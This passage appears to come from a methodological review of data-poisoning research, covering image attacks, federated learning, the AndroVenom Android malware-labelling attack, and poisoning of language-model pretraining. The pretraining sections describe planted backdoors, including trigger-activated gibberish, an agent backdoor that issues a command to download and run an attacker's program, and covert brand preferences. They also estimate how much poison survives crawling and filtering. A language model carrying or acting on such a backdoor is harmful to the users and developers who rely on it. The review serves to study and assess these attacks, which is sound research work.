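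Here *t* is the target, *b* is the base and *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers the network computes just before its final decision. The first term moves the poison's features towards the target's. The second keeps its pixels close to the base's, so that a person would still give it the base's label, such as "frog". The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

In the first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues took a network already trained on a large image collection, froze its feature layers and trained only the final layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target, and a single poisoned picture worked every time. Accuracy on the test pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. They warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. Here the final layer had more weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), so it could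 fit every picture, including the poison.

The attack became much harder when all the layers could change. A smaller network trained with a single poisoned frog still classified the target airplane as an airplane. To see why, suppose each image has two features, and frogs usually have a high value for the first and airplanes a high value for the second.

| Stage | Target airplane | Poisoned frog |
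|---|---|---|
| Before training on the poison | (1.0, 4.0) | (1.1, 3.9) |
| After training the final layer only | (1.0, 4.0) | (1.1, 3.9) |
| After training all layers | (1.0, 4.0) | (3.8, 1.2) |

If the features can't change, the final layer has to classify (1.1, 3.9) as a frog, and will probably classify the neighbouring airplane as one too. If the earlier layers can change, the network can learn to give the poisoned picture features like those of an ordinary frog, which moves it away from the airplane. Shafahi and colleagues observed this separation in their network. A simulation that adds the vector (1.1, 3.9) to a stored table with the label "frog" would therefore represent training well when the features are fixed, but badly when the earlier layers can change.

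To keep the poison and the target together, the attack used 50 poisoned pictures made from different bases, with a faint copy of the target blended into each. The network then had to find features that separated the target from all 50. With the target at 30% opacity, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. In another test, it made the network classify 53% of randomly chosen airplanes as frogs, and 70% of the airplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence.

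Even this retraining was mild. The network began with weights learned from clean pictures and made ten more passes through the data, so the result may not hold for a network trained from scratch. The researchers also gave each poisoned picture its base's label. They argue that someone who didn't know the target and didn't see the pictures side by side would probably not flag them, and the 60% figure depends on that being right.

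### Choosing the features first

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much of an attack's effect is lost when poisoned features are turned into images. Their attacker wants to lower the overall accuracy of a classifier with frozen feature layers. The attacker first finds final-layer weights that classify badly, then finds poisoned feature vectors that would lead training to those weights. At those weights, the gradient from the poisoned data must cancel the gradient from the clean data. Finally, the attacker searches for images with those features.

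The researchers added 1,500 poisoned samples to 50,000 clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Without poison, the classifier was right 89.71% of the time.

| Poison added | Accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Edited feature vectors | 53.10% | 36.61 |
| Pictures optimised directly, with no limit on their appearance | 60.17% | 29.54 |
| Pictures optimised directly, but kept close to ordinary ones | 87.21% | 2.50 |
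| Pictures that a second network generated from the chosen features | 85.49% | 4.22 |
| Pictures matched to the chosen features and kept close to ordinary ones | 83.41% | 6.30 |

The first row is a feature-space simulation, and Lu and colleagues do not regard it as a viable attack. Their best method for making ordinary-looking pictures had about a sixth of its effect. Even with 50,000 poisoned pictures, as many as the clean ones, the same method lowered accuracy by 20.54 points, still far less than 1,500 edited vectors did.

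The attacker can lower accuracy further by letting the pictures look stranger. With a much weaker similarity requirement, 1,500 matched pictures lowered accuracy by 14.37 points. However, people could easily pick these pictures out, and their pixel values reached about 5.5 times the normal range. The pictures optimised with no limit looked like noise.

This comes close to a paired test, because the clean data, feature layers and random seed stayed the same. But it measures how well particular searches turned features into pictures. A better search might lose less, so 6.30 points is not an upper bound on the effect real pictures could have.

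A second experiment shows how a simple filter can change the ranking of attacks. Lu and colleagues used a larger network that others had trained on a different image collection. Matched pictures now lowered accuracy by 21.53 points, and by 33.45 points with a weaker similarity requirement. But 181 of the 1,500 pictures in the first set and 274 in the second had abnormally large pixel values. Removing these reduced the losses to 7.21 and 6.65 points, which made the second attack slightly weaker than the first.

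Freezing the feature layers made the attack in Poison Frogs easier, but it weakened another attack that Lu and colleagues tested, which slightly alters every training picture. In an earlier study, that attack had lowered the accuracy of a network trained from random weights by 74.84 points. When the network started from pre-trained feature layers, accuracy fell by 26.43 points if training could change those layers, and by only 7.55 if they stayed frozen. A simulation with stored features could therefore overstate one attack and understate another.

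### Benchmarks, physical triggers and tools for artists

Success rates are hard to compare across papers because the set-ups differ in so many ways. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) proposed a common benchmark for poisoning attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passananti and colleagues, 2021) looked at the exploitation step, using physical objects as triggers. An object looks different to a camera as the light, distance and angle change, while a pattern pasted into an image file has the same pixels every time, so a backdoor that works on edited files may fail on photographs.

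More recently, image poisoning has moved outside the laboratory with Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to disrupt image generators trained on them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded it 250,000 times within five days of its release. Its makers had shown that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt an image generator's response to a particular prompt. But the paper also cites later work in which such protections weakened once model trainers adapted or enlarged the pictures before training. The downloads are evidence that many people were willing to use such a tool, but not that any company's model changed.

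### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. The next token in the text serves as the label, so the attacker has no separate source of labels to fool. A researcher can insert real poisoned documents into a private copy of the training data, but this test assumes that a crawler would have collected the documents and that filters would have kept them.

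*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest experiment of this kind at the time. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. The other half, which were all from the two smallest sizes, trained on either half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

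The attack's effect was measured by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoning ratio hardly affected the attack's success, which was about the same when the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens (for the 600-million-parameter model) and 0.00016% (for the largest model). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

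In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the training data. This held when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. It also held when they fine-tuned already trained models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

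The researchers conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger training sets give an attacker more places to put the same few documents. Whether this is true depends on where the extra data comes from. A poisoned page has a better chance of getting in if the developer accepts more of the web, but its chance may not change if the developer buys books or generates text instead.

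Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it without training the model further. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive a realistic version of the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they state that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

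### Would the documents reach the training set?

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poison would get into pretraining data through public comment sections. They avoided interfering with live systems, as did Carlini and colleagues, who measured access to image datasets without supplying any poison. Graf and colleagues took 181,857 archived pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open training sets, and replaced existing comments in their own copies with poisoned ones. They then ran the pages through one open developer's text extraction and filtering.

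| Condition | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% of crawled pages |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% of those pages |
| The page then passes the filters | 5.5% of the remaining pages |

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try to poison about 190,000.

The first rate is probably too high because it counts every page on which the researchers detected comments, and some sites have protections against automated posting that an archived page doesn't show. Other developers also use different filters. The poison itself didn't seem to lower the pass rate much, however, since pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time.

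Combining this estimate with the 250-document result is also risky because the two studies used different kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues used documents that averaged 1,680 tokens and served only as poison, while Graf and colleagues used comments that averaged 37.5 words and appeared on pages full of other text. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims in poison meant to change a model's beliefs. A pipeline with this step might therefore stop the attack for which 250 documents were enough.

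They also considered advertisements as a way to put text on many websites. The text that a standard crawler extracts did not include the advertisement's content, so the collection rate was effectively zero. A study that inserted the same text directly into a training set could not have revealed this.

### Does the backdoor survive later training?

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example conversations and then on people's preferences or on tasks with checkable answers. Two 2026 studies tracked poison into these later stages and found opposite trends.

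Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and measured how often the model preferred wording that favoured the attacker's choice. After pretraining, the poison had raised this rate by 18.6 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters and by 19.0 points in one with 1.3 billion. After further training on clean conversations, the increases had fallen to 7.4 and 2.6 points. A test that stopped after pretraining would have greatly overstated the effect on the finished models, especially the larger one.

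Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison, then trained them through three clean stages to become agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. The final success rates with the more effective of their two kinds of poison were as follows:

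| Model size | Trigger that can occur in a user's ordinary request | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. An agent with only an 8% chance of issuing the command on each attempt would still score about 93%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for this attack, but the 92.7% isn't comparable with success rates from a single attempt.

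Here, stopping after pretraining would have understated the danger. The success rate was low then because the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format the agent uses. It rose after the first clean stage, reaching 92.0% for the largest model with the ordinary trigger, and the next two stages barely changed it.

Several differences between the studies could explain why the effect grew with model size in one and shrank in the other. One study planted a preference and the other a fixed command, and their model sizes only partly overlapped. Neither result supports a general rule about whether later training removes poison, so researchers have to test the particular behaviour they are worried about.

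The agent attack also needed far more poison than the gibberish attack. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, but this came from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced the command on only 0.8%. The 250-document result covers one behaviour, measured before the later stages, so it doesn't show how much poison attacks on language models need in general.

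Hu and colleagues assumed that their documents would enter the training data, and inserted them into a collection that others had already filtered. An attacker would have to try almost 400 million pages to get half a million such documents into the training data, if they got in at the 0.13% rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments.

### Poison already on the web

Some website owners now deliberately serve misleading material to the crawlers that collect training data, so Zhang and colleagues could study its collection without releasing any poison of their own. They examined a service called Poison Fountain, which generates faulty text and code, and "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages, mainly to waste their time.

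They checked eight public addresses where people had said such tools were running. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct generated documents from three of those addresses.

| Source | Distinct documents |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 |
| Nepenthes, a tarpit | 495 |
| A blogger's own tarpit | 55 |
| The other five addresses | 0 |

The tools' developers ran all three successful sources themselves. The failures had ordinary causes. For example, one site blocked AI crawlers, and another displayed its text in a way that the archive doesn't record. Zhang and colleagues also found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset, so such material can reach a finished training set.

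They then tested filtering offline. Three researchers checked 164 samples of Poison Fountain's code and found defects in 66.5% of them. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub, because the filters examine the form of code and this code was well formed. The result applies only if somebody uploads the code to public repositories, where this pipeline gets its files.

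This is better evidence of collection than any simulation, but the amounts are tiny and nobody has linked these documents to a change in a trained model. Faulty code without a trigger might not have the same effect as the 250 carefully designed documents.

### How many devices does the attacker control?

In federated learning, a server sends a shared model to many devices, such as phones. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns an update, the change it would make to the model's weights. The server averages the updates and repeats the process. The data stays on the devices, so the server can't inspect it. Zhao and colleagues note that malicious participants are harder to detect and hold responsible in this setting.

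An attacker who controls a device can change its data and labels, or send a false update without training on anything. To simulate either attack, a researcher chooses how many of the simulated devices are compromised. This skips most of the work of a real attack, in which somebody would have to take over those devices or register false ones, and keep the server from excluding them.

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) re-examined such attacks under production conditions. The number of compromised devices makes a large difference. Take a hypothetical system with a million devices, where the server picks 100 at random for each round of training.

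| Share compromised | Devices the attacker needs | Average number picked per round | Rounds with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 20 | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose 100 devices each send an update consisting of a single number, and every honest device sends +1. One compromised device that sends −1 lowers the average from 1 to 0.98. If it sends −99 instead, the average falls to zero and the model does not change in that round. The server can easily defend against this by limiting every update to a size of 1, which brings the average back to 0.98. With 20 compromised devices, the same limit leaves an average of 0.6. A researcher who assumes that 20% of devices are compromised might conclude that the defence is poor, while one who assumes 0.1% would find that it works very well.

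This example is about slowing down training in general. A backdoor could be harder to stop, because honest devices may have no data containing the trigger, so their updates would not correct the model's response to it. An attacker might also easily control a large share of the devices in a small system, or in one that lets anyone register thousands of false devices. Researchers should therefore justify the share they choose for the particular system and report results for several values.

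### Which steps each field tests

Here is how studies in the three fields usually treat the five steps of an attack.

| Step | Images | Language-model pretraining | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Researchers make real poisoned pictures | Researchers write or generate real documents | Researchers create the poisoned data or updates but assume control of the devices |
| Labelling | Researchers assign the labels and assume a person would agree | The text needs no separate label | The attacker sets the labels on compromised devices |
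| Collection | Researchers assume it | Most assume it, though Graf and colleagues simulated it and Zhang and colleagues observed it | Researchers assume it when they choose the share of compromised devices |
| Training | Researchers test it, sometimes on the final layer only | Researchers test it on fairly small models, and sometimes stop after pretraining | Researchers test it with simulated devices |
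| Exploitation | Researchers usually test image files, not photographs of physical triggers | Researchers test it with prompts in a laboratory | Researchers test the shared model in a laboratory |

The language-model studies each cover a step that another leaves out, but combining their results may mislead because they involve different kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues followed comments through the filters, Souly and colleagues studied gibberish, Hu and colleagues studied an agent backdoor, and Zhang and colleagues found faulty code online. A survival rate measured on one kind may be wrong for the others, just as a labelling rate measured on easily built malware files may be wrong for other malware. For a stronger test, researchers could use private copies of the data to run one kind of poison through simulated collection and filtering, pretrain a model on whatever survived, and measure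 the model's behaviour again after the later training stages.

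## Judging a finished study: AndroVenom

AndroVenom makes antivirus engines label harmless Android apps as malicious, so that detectors are trained on wrong labels. Lan and colleagues studied it with a live test, a local replica and two simulations. They tested the labelling step more directly than most poisoning researchers do, but one of their two main results depends on feature vectors that nobody turned into apps.

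### How the attack works

The attacker takes a harmless app, adds a small file that many antivirus engines already recognise as malicious, and rebuilds the app. The app behaves as before, but an engine that finds the file flags the whole app. The attacker then uploads the app to VirusTotal, where anyone who builds a dataset by counting the engines' verdicts may mislabel it as malware. The victims are detectors that other people train on those verdicts. Lan and colleagues do not assume that antivirus companies retrain their own engines on uploaded files.

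The added file sits in a part of the app that common feature extractors ignore. Lan and colleagues used Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan, which describes an app by how central certain functions are in its network of calls. They report that each extractor produces the same vector before and after the file is added. In the earlier notation, the intended change δ and the side effects η are both zero, and only the label differs.

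Building such apps is easy. Lan and colleagues rebuilt 20,284 of 20,769 harmless apps (97.7%) without errors.

### What the live test measured

The researchers chose ten recognisable files, inserted a randomly chosen one into each of the 20,284 apps, and uploaded 160 of the results to VirusTotal. VirusTotal's engines flagged all 160. On average, 13 ± 2 of the 62 engines available at the time flagged each app. A standard tool for combining the engines' malware names also assigned every app to the same family as the added file, so an attacker could choose the family as well as the label.

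Thirteen detections are enough to label an app malicious under most labelling rules. *MH-1M* (2025) built eight versions of its Android dataset, which required between one and eight detections for a malicious label, and recommends at least four. An app with 13 detections would be labelled malicious under all eight rules, and probably under EMBER2024's rule of five unrelated products, but not under a rule that required half the engines.

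In their introduction, however, Lan and colleagues give an average of 20 engines instead of 13. They may have been thinking of the added files, since they required each file to trigger more than 20 detections on its own, and the ten files triggered between 21 and 46. They may also have been thinking of the two apps they describe as case studies, which triggered 22 each, or have confused a count with a percentage, since 13 out of 62 is 21%. The figure of 13 is more reliable because it comes from a random sample of modified apps. The difference would decide whether the attack worked under a rule that required 15 detections.

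Lan and colleagues also argue that a file with 13 detections has a stable label, because Zhu and colleagues found that labels rarely change with thresholds in this range. But a threshold is the number of detections a dataset builder requires, not the number a file has. A file with 13 detections is well above a threshold of four but has no margin at a threshold of 13.

The verdicts also come from the day of submission and could change later. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) treats the first VirusTotal report on an app and later reanalyses as separate data. Because every AndroVenom detection depends on one small file, many of the detections could disappear together if vendors decided that the file was harmless inside an Android app.

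The same dependence makes the effective sample smaller than 160 apps. If all 160 were independent trials, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate was above 98%. But the engines were responding to the added files, and there were only ten, each in about 16 apps. The test is strong evidence that these ten files worked in almost any app at the time, but weaker evidence about how easily an attacker could find ten more once vendors had responded.

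To check that rebuilding alone did not cause the detections, the researchers submitted all 20,284 rebuilt apps without the added file, and the engines flagged none. This control is very convincing, and its result is surprisingly clean. If "flagged" means flagged by any engine, about 62 engines returned some 1.26 million verdicts without a false alarm.

The control upload was about 127 times as large as the test upload. Lan and colleagues signed the rebuilt apps with a certificate that described them as made for research, but they mention public comments and a deletion request only for the 160 apps with added files. The control apps had correct labels, so they were much less likely to mislead a detector, but uploading them still added thousands of altered copies of other people's software to a shared collection. A far smaller control would have been enough. Testing 300 apps with no detections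 would have shown that the false-alarm rate was below 1% at the same confidence level, and submitting the same 160 apps without the added file would have allowed a direct comparison.

### A detection rate that cannot be 2%

In the local replica, nine of the 14 antivirus products worked offline. The researchers managed to install 19,067 of the modified apps, and at least one product flagged every one of them.

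AndroVenom reports an average detection rate of "2±0.02%". If each app triggered at least one of nine products, the average rate can't be lower than one in nine, or 11%. Even if all 14 products were counted, the minimum would be 7%.

| Possible meaning of the figure | Detections per app | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the nine working products | 0.18 | No, because every app had at least one |
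| 2% of VirusTotal's 62 engines | 1.24 | Arithmetically, but those engines were not in the replica |
| Two of the nine products, with a stray percent sign | 2 | Yes, and the rate would be 22% |

The last reading seems the most likely. Lan and colleagues describe the local rate as lower than the 21% on VirusTotal, and attribute the drop to phones' smaller sets of detection rules. But if the local rate was 22%, there was no drop to explain. Only the raw results could settle which reading is correct.

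On any reading consistent with the reported results, an app in the replica averaged only one or two detections, too few for a malicious label under the rule requiring four or five. The replica shows that some phone products react to the added files, but it doesn't reproduce the labelling step. The researchers also did not train a detector on the replica's verdicts.

One case study suggests the two settings differ in less predictable ways. Three of the nine local products flagged the modified app, although none of their counterparts on VirusTotal had.

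### The accuracy attack: a close simulation

Lan and colleagues simulated two attacks on training. The first was meant to make detectors worse in general. They took about 41,000 apps, half of them malicious, trained detectors on 80% and tested them on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits. They simulated poison by relabeling randomly chosen benign training apps as malicious.

This is a feature-space simulation, but its vectors closely match those of the real attack. A modified app would have the same vector as the original, so the researcher only has to change the label. The live test directly supports the assumption that such apps get a malicious label, but whether a victim would collect them remains untested.

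The claim that the vectors stay the same should be checked, though. It rests on an analysis of which parts of an app the extractors read, and Lan and colleagues don't say how many apps' vectors they compared. Rebuilding increased the median app's size by about 1.4%, which is 280 kilobytes for a 20-megabyte app. The largest of the ten files was under 5 kilobytes, so rebuilding must have changed something else. That change may not affect the vectors, and running the extractors on the 20,284 pairs of apps would show whether it does.

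The simulation also seems to replace the original apps with mislabelled versions, though adding those versions to the training set would have been just as easy. In a real attack, the harmless original would still be on Google Play, and a dataset builder might collect both versions. The training set would then contain the same vector twice, once labelled benign and once labelled malicious. The correctly labelled copy could weaken the attack, and the conflicting labels would be an obvious sign of tampering. Lan and colleagues suggest looking for apps with nearly identical features and conflicting labels, but they can't measure how well this would work in their simulation if the originals are missing.

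The table shows how much malware the detectors caught with no poison, then with 1% and 20% of the training set mislabelled.

| Detector | At a 0.1% false-positive rate | At a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1% → 56.9% → 23.4% | 92.4% → 91.4% → 57.3% |
| Drebin, decision trees | 85.2% → 83.9% → 71.8% | 96.5% → 96.0% → 91.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% → 43.3% → 7.9% | 90.3% → 88.3% → 46.7% |
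| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% → 56.4% → 40.8% | 85.8% → 85.0% → 80.5% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% → 66.0% → 56.2% | 88.4% → 88.5% → 81.6% |

Large amounts of poison clearly do damage, especially to the neural network. But in the abstract, Lan and colleagues claim a denial of service with as little as 1% poison, and at that level no detector lost more than 2 percentage points when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of benign apps. At the stricter limit of 0.1%, the losses ranged from 1.3 to 11.6 points. In the introduction, they give a figure of 15% for low false-positive rates, which matches none of these losses.

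The loss was larger, 20.4 points for the neural network, in a separate experiment with 1,000 apps. But the test set contained only about 100 benign apps, so one false alarm would already be a rate of about 1%. The 0.1% limit therefore allowed none, and a single high-scoring benign app could set the threshold. This probably helps explain why results varied so much between splits, with a standard deviation of 25 points for the neural network even without poison.

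The counts show that the poisoning ratios are percentages of the whole training set, although Lan and colleagues describe them as percentages of the benign training apps. At a ratio of 20%, for example, they relabelled 6,575 apps, about 40% of the benign ones.

The study's dataset also suggests a limit on how much poison would get into the training data. It has 100 to 114 malicious apps from each of 196 families, and the ten added files belong to nine families. Someone building a dataset with no more than 114 apps per family would accept at most 1,026 modified apps. About 820 of those would land in the training split, making up 2.5% of it, even if the poison displaced every genuine sample from those nine families. An attacker could get around this limit by using files from more families, but the results for 10% and 20% poisoning apply to a victim much less selective than the people who assembled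 this dataset.

### The TikTok attack: vectors without apps

The second simulation was meant to make detectors flag one harmless app, TikTok, without reducing their general accuracy. A real attacker would make several variants of TikTok, each with extra code that did not change how the app worked, and get the engines to flag them. A detector trained on the variants might then flag the genuine app.

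Lan and colleagues generated these variants as vectors and labelled them malicious, without building any of them. For Drebin, each variant had one feature that TikTok lacked. Adding just one feature is plausible for many features, but a real edit might add others too, and the researchers did not check whether each added feature could occur alone.

The MaMaDroid variants have a more serious problem. MaMaDroid sorts an app's function calls into groups and records the probability that a call from one group leads to each of the others. For every group that makes calls, these probabilities must add up to 1. Lan and colleagues made each variant by adding 0.1 to one probability, and they describe no adjustment to the rest. The example below shows the effect on an invented group with three possible destinations.

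| | To A | To B | To C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original app | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| After adding 0.1 to C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| After dividing by the new total | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 1.00 |

No app could produce the middle row, because the shares of calls add up to more than 100%. If the group originally made no calls, adding 0.1 would give a total of 0.1, which is also impossible. The researchers may have rescaled the probabilities without mentioning it, and their code would show whether they did.

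Rescaling would make the row possible but not necessarily practical. If the original app made ten calls from this group (six, three and one), one extra call to C would give the last row. If it made 10,000 in the same proportions, the attacker would have to add 1,000 calls.

Lan and colleagues say they made the MalScan variants the same way, by changing a transition probability. But MalScan records how central each function is in the network of calls and has no transition probabilities, so it isn't clear what they changed.

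These errors may not have affected the outcome much. All the variants stayed close to TikTok, and a few near-copies labeled malicious might have fooled the detectors no matter how the researchers had varied them. But this is a guess, which a test with real apps could have confirmed.

The success rates below come from ten retrained models, one for each split of the data.

| Detector | 5 variants, 1% false positives | 5 variants, 0.1% false positives | 100 variants, 0.1% false positives |
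|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, decision trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Lan and colleagues write that five variants, or 0.015% of the training set, are enough to attack all three Drebin detectors successfully at a 1% false-positive rate. Five variants succeeded every time against two of the detectors, but only eight times out of ten against the neural network. With 1,000 variants, the success rate against the neural network was still 80%.

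At the 0.1% rate, the linear model never misclassified TikTok, even with 1,000 variants. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that the attack works regardless of the type of classifier. Lan and colleagues also write that the decision trees were significantly easier to fool than the neural network with 10 and 50 variants, but with 10 variants the success rate was 30% against the trees and 40% against the network.

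The attack is harder at the 0.1% false-positive rate than at 1%. Each test set contained about 4,000 benign apps, so TikTok has to look as suspicious as the four most suspicious of them at the 0.1% rate, compared with the top 40 at 1%. A company that scans millions of harmless apps would probably prefer the 0.1% rate, although most of these detectors miss a lot of malware at that rate even without poisoning.

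All the results are also for one app, TikTok. The attack succeeded ten times out of ten, so it doesn't seem to depend much on how the researchers split the data, but we can't infer much from this about other apps. TikTok may be unusually easy or hard to push across the classifier's decision boundary. A company's training data would probably also include many genuine versions of TikTok labelled benign, and Lan and colleagues do not report how many their training data contained.

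### A defence tested on a different dose

In the abstract, Lan and colleagues state that the targeted attack needs only 0.015% of the training data and evades anomaly detectors. The 0.015% figure comes from an experiment that used five variants as poison, while the test against detectors used 100.

The defence, Deep k-NN, flags training samples whose labels differ from those of their *k* nearest neighbours. Lan and colleagues tried it with *k* = 3 and *k* = 11, and it generally failed at the 1% false-positive rate. They suggest it failed because the variants lie close together, so a variant's nearest neighbours tend to be other variants with the same label.

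That explanation works for 100 variants, since all 11 nearest neighbours of each can be other variants. With only five variants, each can have at most four others among its 11 neighbours. If the remaining seven were benign apps, the filter would remove all five variants. With *k* = 3, all three neighbours could still be variants, so the filter could keep them. The defence might therefore have stopped the headline five-variant attack, at least with *k* = 11, but nobody tested this.

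Such a filter may be impractical anyway, because it greatly reduces malware detection. With *k* = 11 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it reduced the attack's success against MaMaDroid from 100% to zero, but it also reduced the share of malware detected from 55.5% to 9.2%. On clean data, the filter lowered detection from 58.9% to 12.1%.

A rule about where files come from might work better against this attack. In their study of Bi-Iocane, Yang and colleagues recommend that dataset builders record each sample's origin. Such records would make a batch of TikTok variants conspicuous if they came from public uploads and lacked the developer's signature. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding an app always invalidates its original signature, which vendors could use to recognise some genuine apps.

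### Ethical reasons and the missing offline test

For the accuracy attack, it was reasonable to use a simulation to avoid polluting VirusTotal's data. The study lost little scientific value by doing so, because uploading thousands more apps would not have changed the feature vectors.

The same reason justifies not uploading variants of TikTok, but it doesn't explain why the researchers built none. They could have made the variants on an isolated machine, run the three extractors and kept the files private. The work would have been manageable, since five variants of each of 50 apps would be 250 files, about 1% of the number of apps they had already rebuilt.

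Comparing each invented vector with the vector of a matching built variant would have closed the main gap. Scanning the variants with the nine offline products could also have shown whether the variants still triggered detections. Using 50 target apps would have shown whether TikTok was typical, and would have provided other targets if TikTok proved hard to rebuild.

An even simpler test would have needed no new code in the apps. If adding a recognisable file leaves the features unchanged, five copies of TikTok with different added files would all have the same vector as TikTok itself. The researchers could have simulated this accurately by adding five identical rows with a malicious label. A victim that removed duplicate vectors would keep only one of these rows, so the researchers could also have tested a single row.

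Neither test would show whether a victim would collect the files. At a collection rate of 1%, an attacker would have to upload about 500 variants to get five into the training set.

### A claim that fits the evidence

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Lan and colleagues make. They conclude that they have demonstrated a realistic attack that can compromise "any ML model trained on crowd-sourced AV data".

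In a small live test, enough antivirus engines flagged each of 160 modified harmless apps on the day of upload for common rules to label it malicious. If such apps replaced correctly labelled ones in 1% of a training set of about 33,000, five common detectors would catch up to 2 percentage points less malware at a 1% false-positive rate and up to 12 points less at 0.1%. In a separate simulation with invented vectors, five false variants of TikTok made four of the five detectors misclassify the app in every run at the 1% rate. At the 0.1% rate, success ranged from 0% to 90%. Nobody has tested whether real variants would have the same effect or whether a victim would collect them.

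This result is still worrying because the study has direct evidence for the labelling step, which is often the hardest part of a simulation with false labels to defend.

### What changed between the preprint and the journal version

Lan and colleagues released a preprint in March 2025, and *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* published a revised version a year later. The journal version adds MalScan, the local replica, the two case studies and statistical tests of the loss in accuracy. It also reports that VirusTotal agreed to delete the 160 apps. The preprint's account of the upload mentions the public comments but no deletion.

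The journal version's most important addition is a few sentences stating that the researchers generated the TikTok variants in feature space and explaining how. The preprint describes the attack as emulated and the variants as variants of the app, all labelled as malware, so a reader could easily have assumed that the researchers had built actual apps. The added explanation makes it possible to notice the problem with MaMaDroid's probabilities.

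The journal version also sorts 15 earlier poisoning studies by whether they manipulate feature vectors or real files, and notes that work on real files can test whether work on vectors is valid. It places six studies in the first group and seven in the second, and leaves two label-flipping studies out of both. Lan and colleagues present their own work as a realistic attack on real files. That description fits the live test, but by their own definition the TikTok experiment belongs in the feature-vector group.
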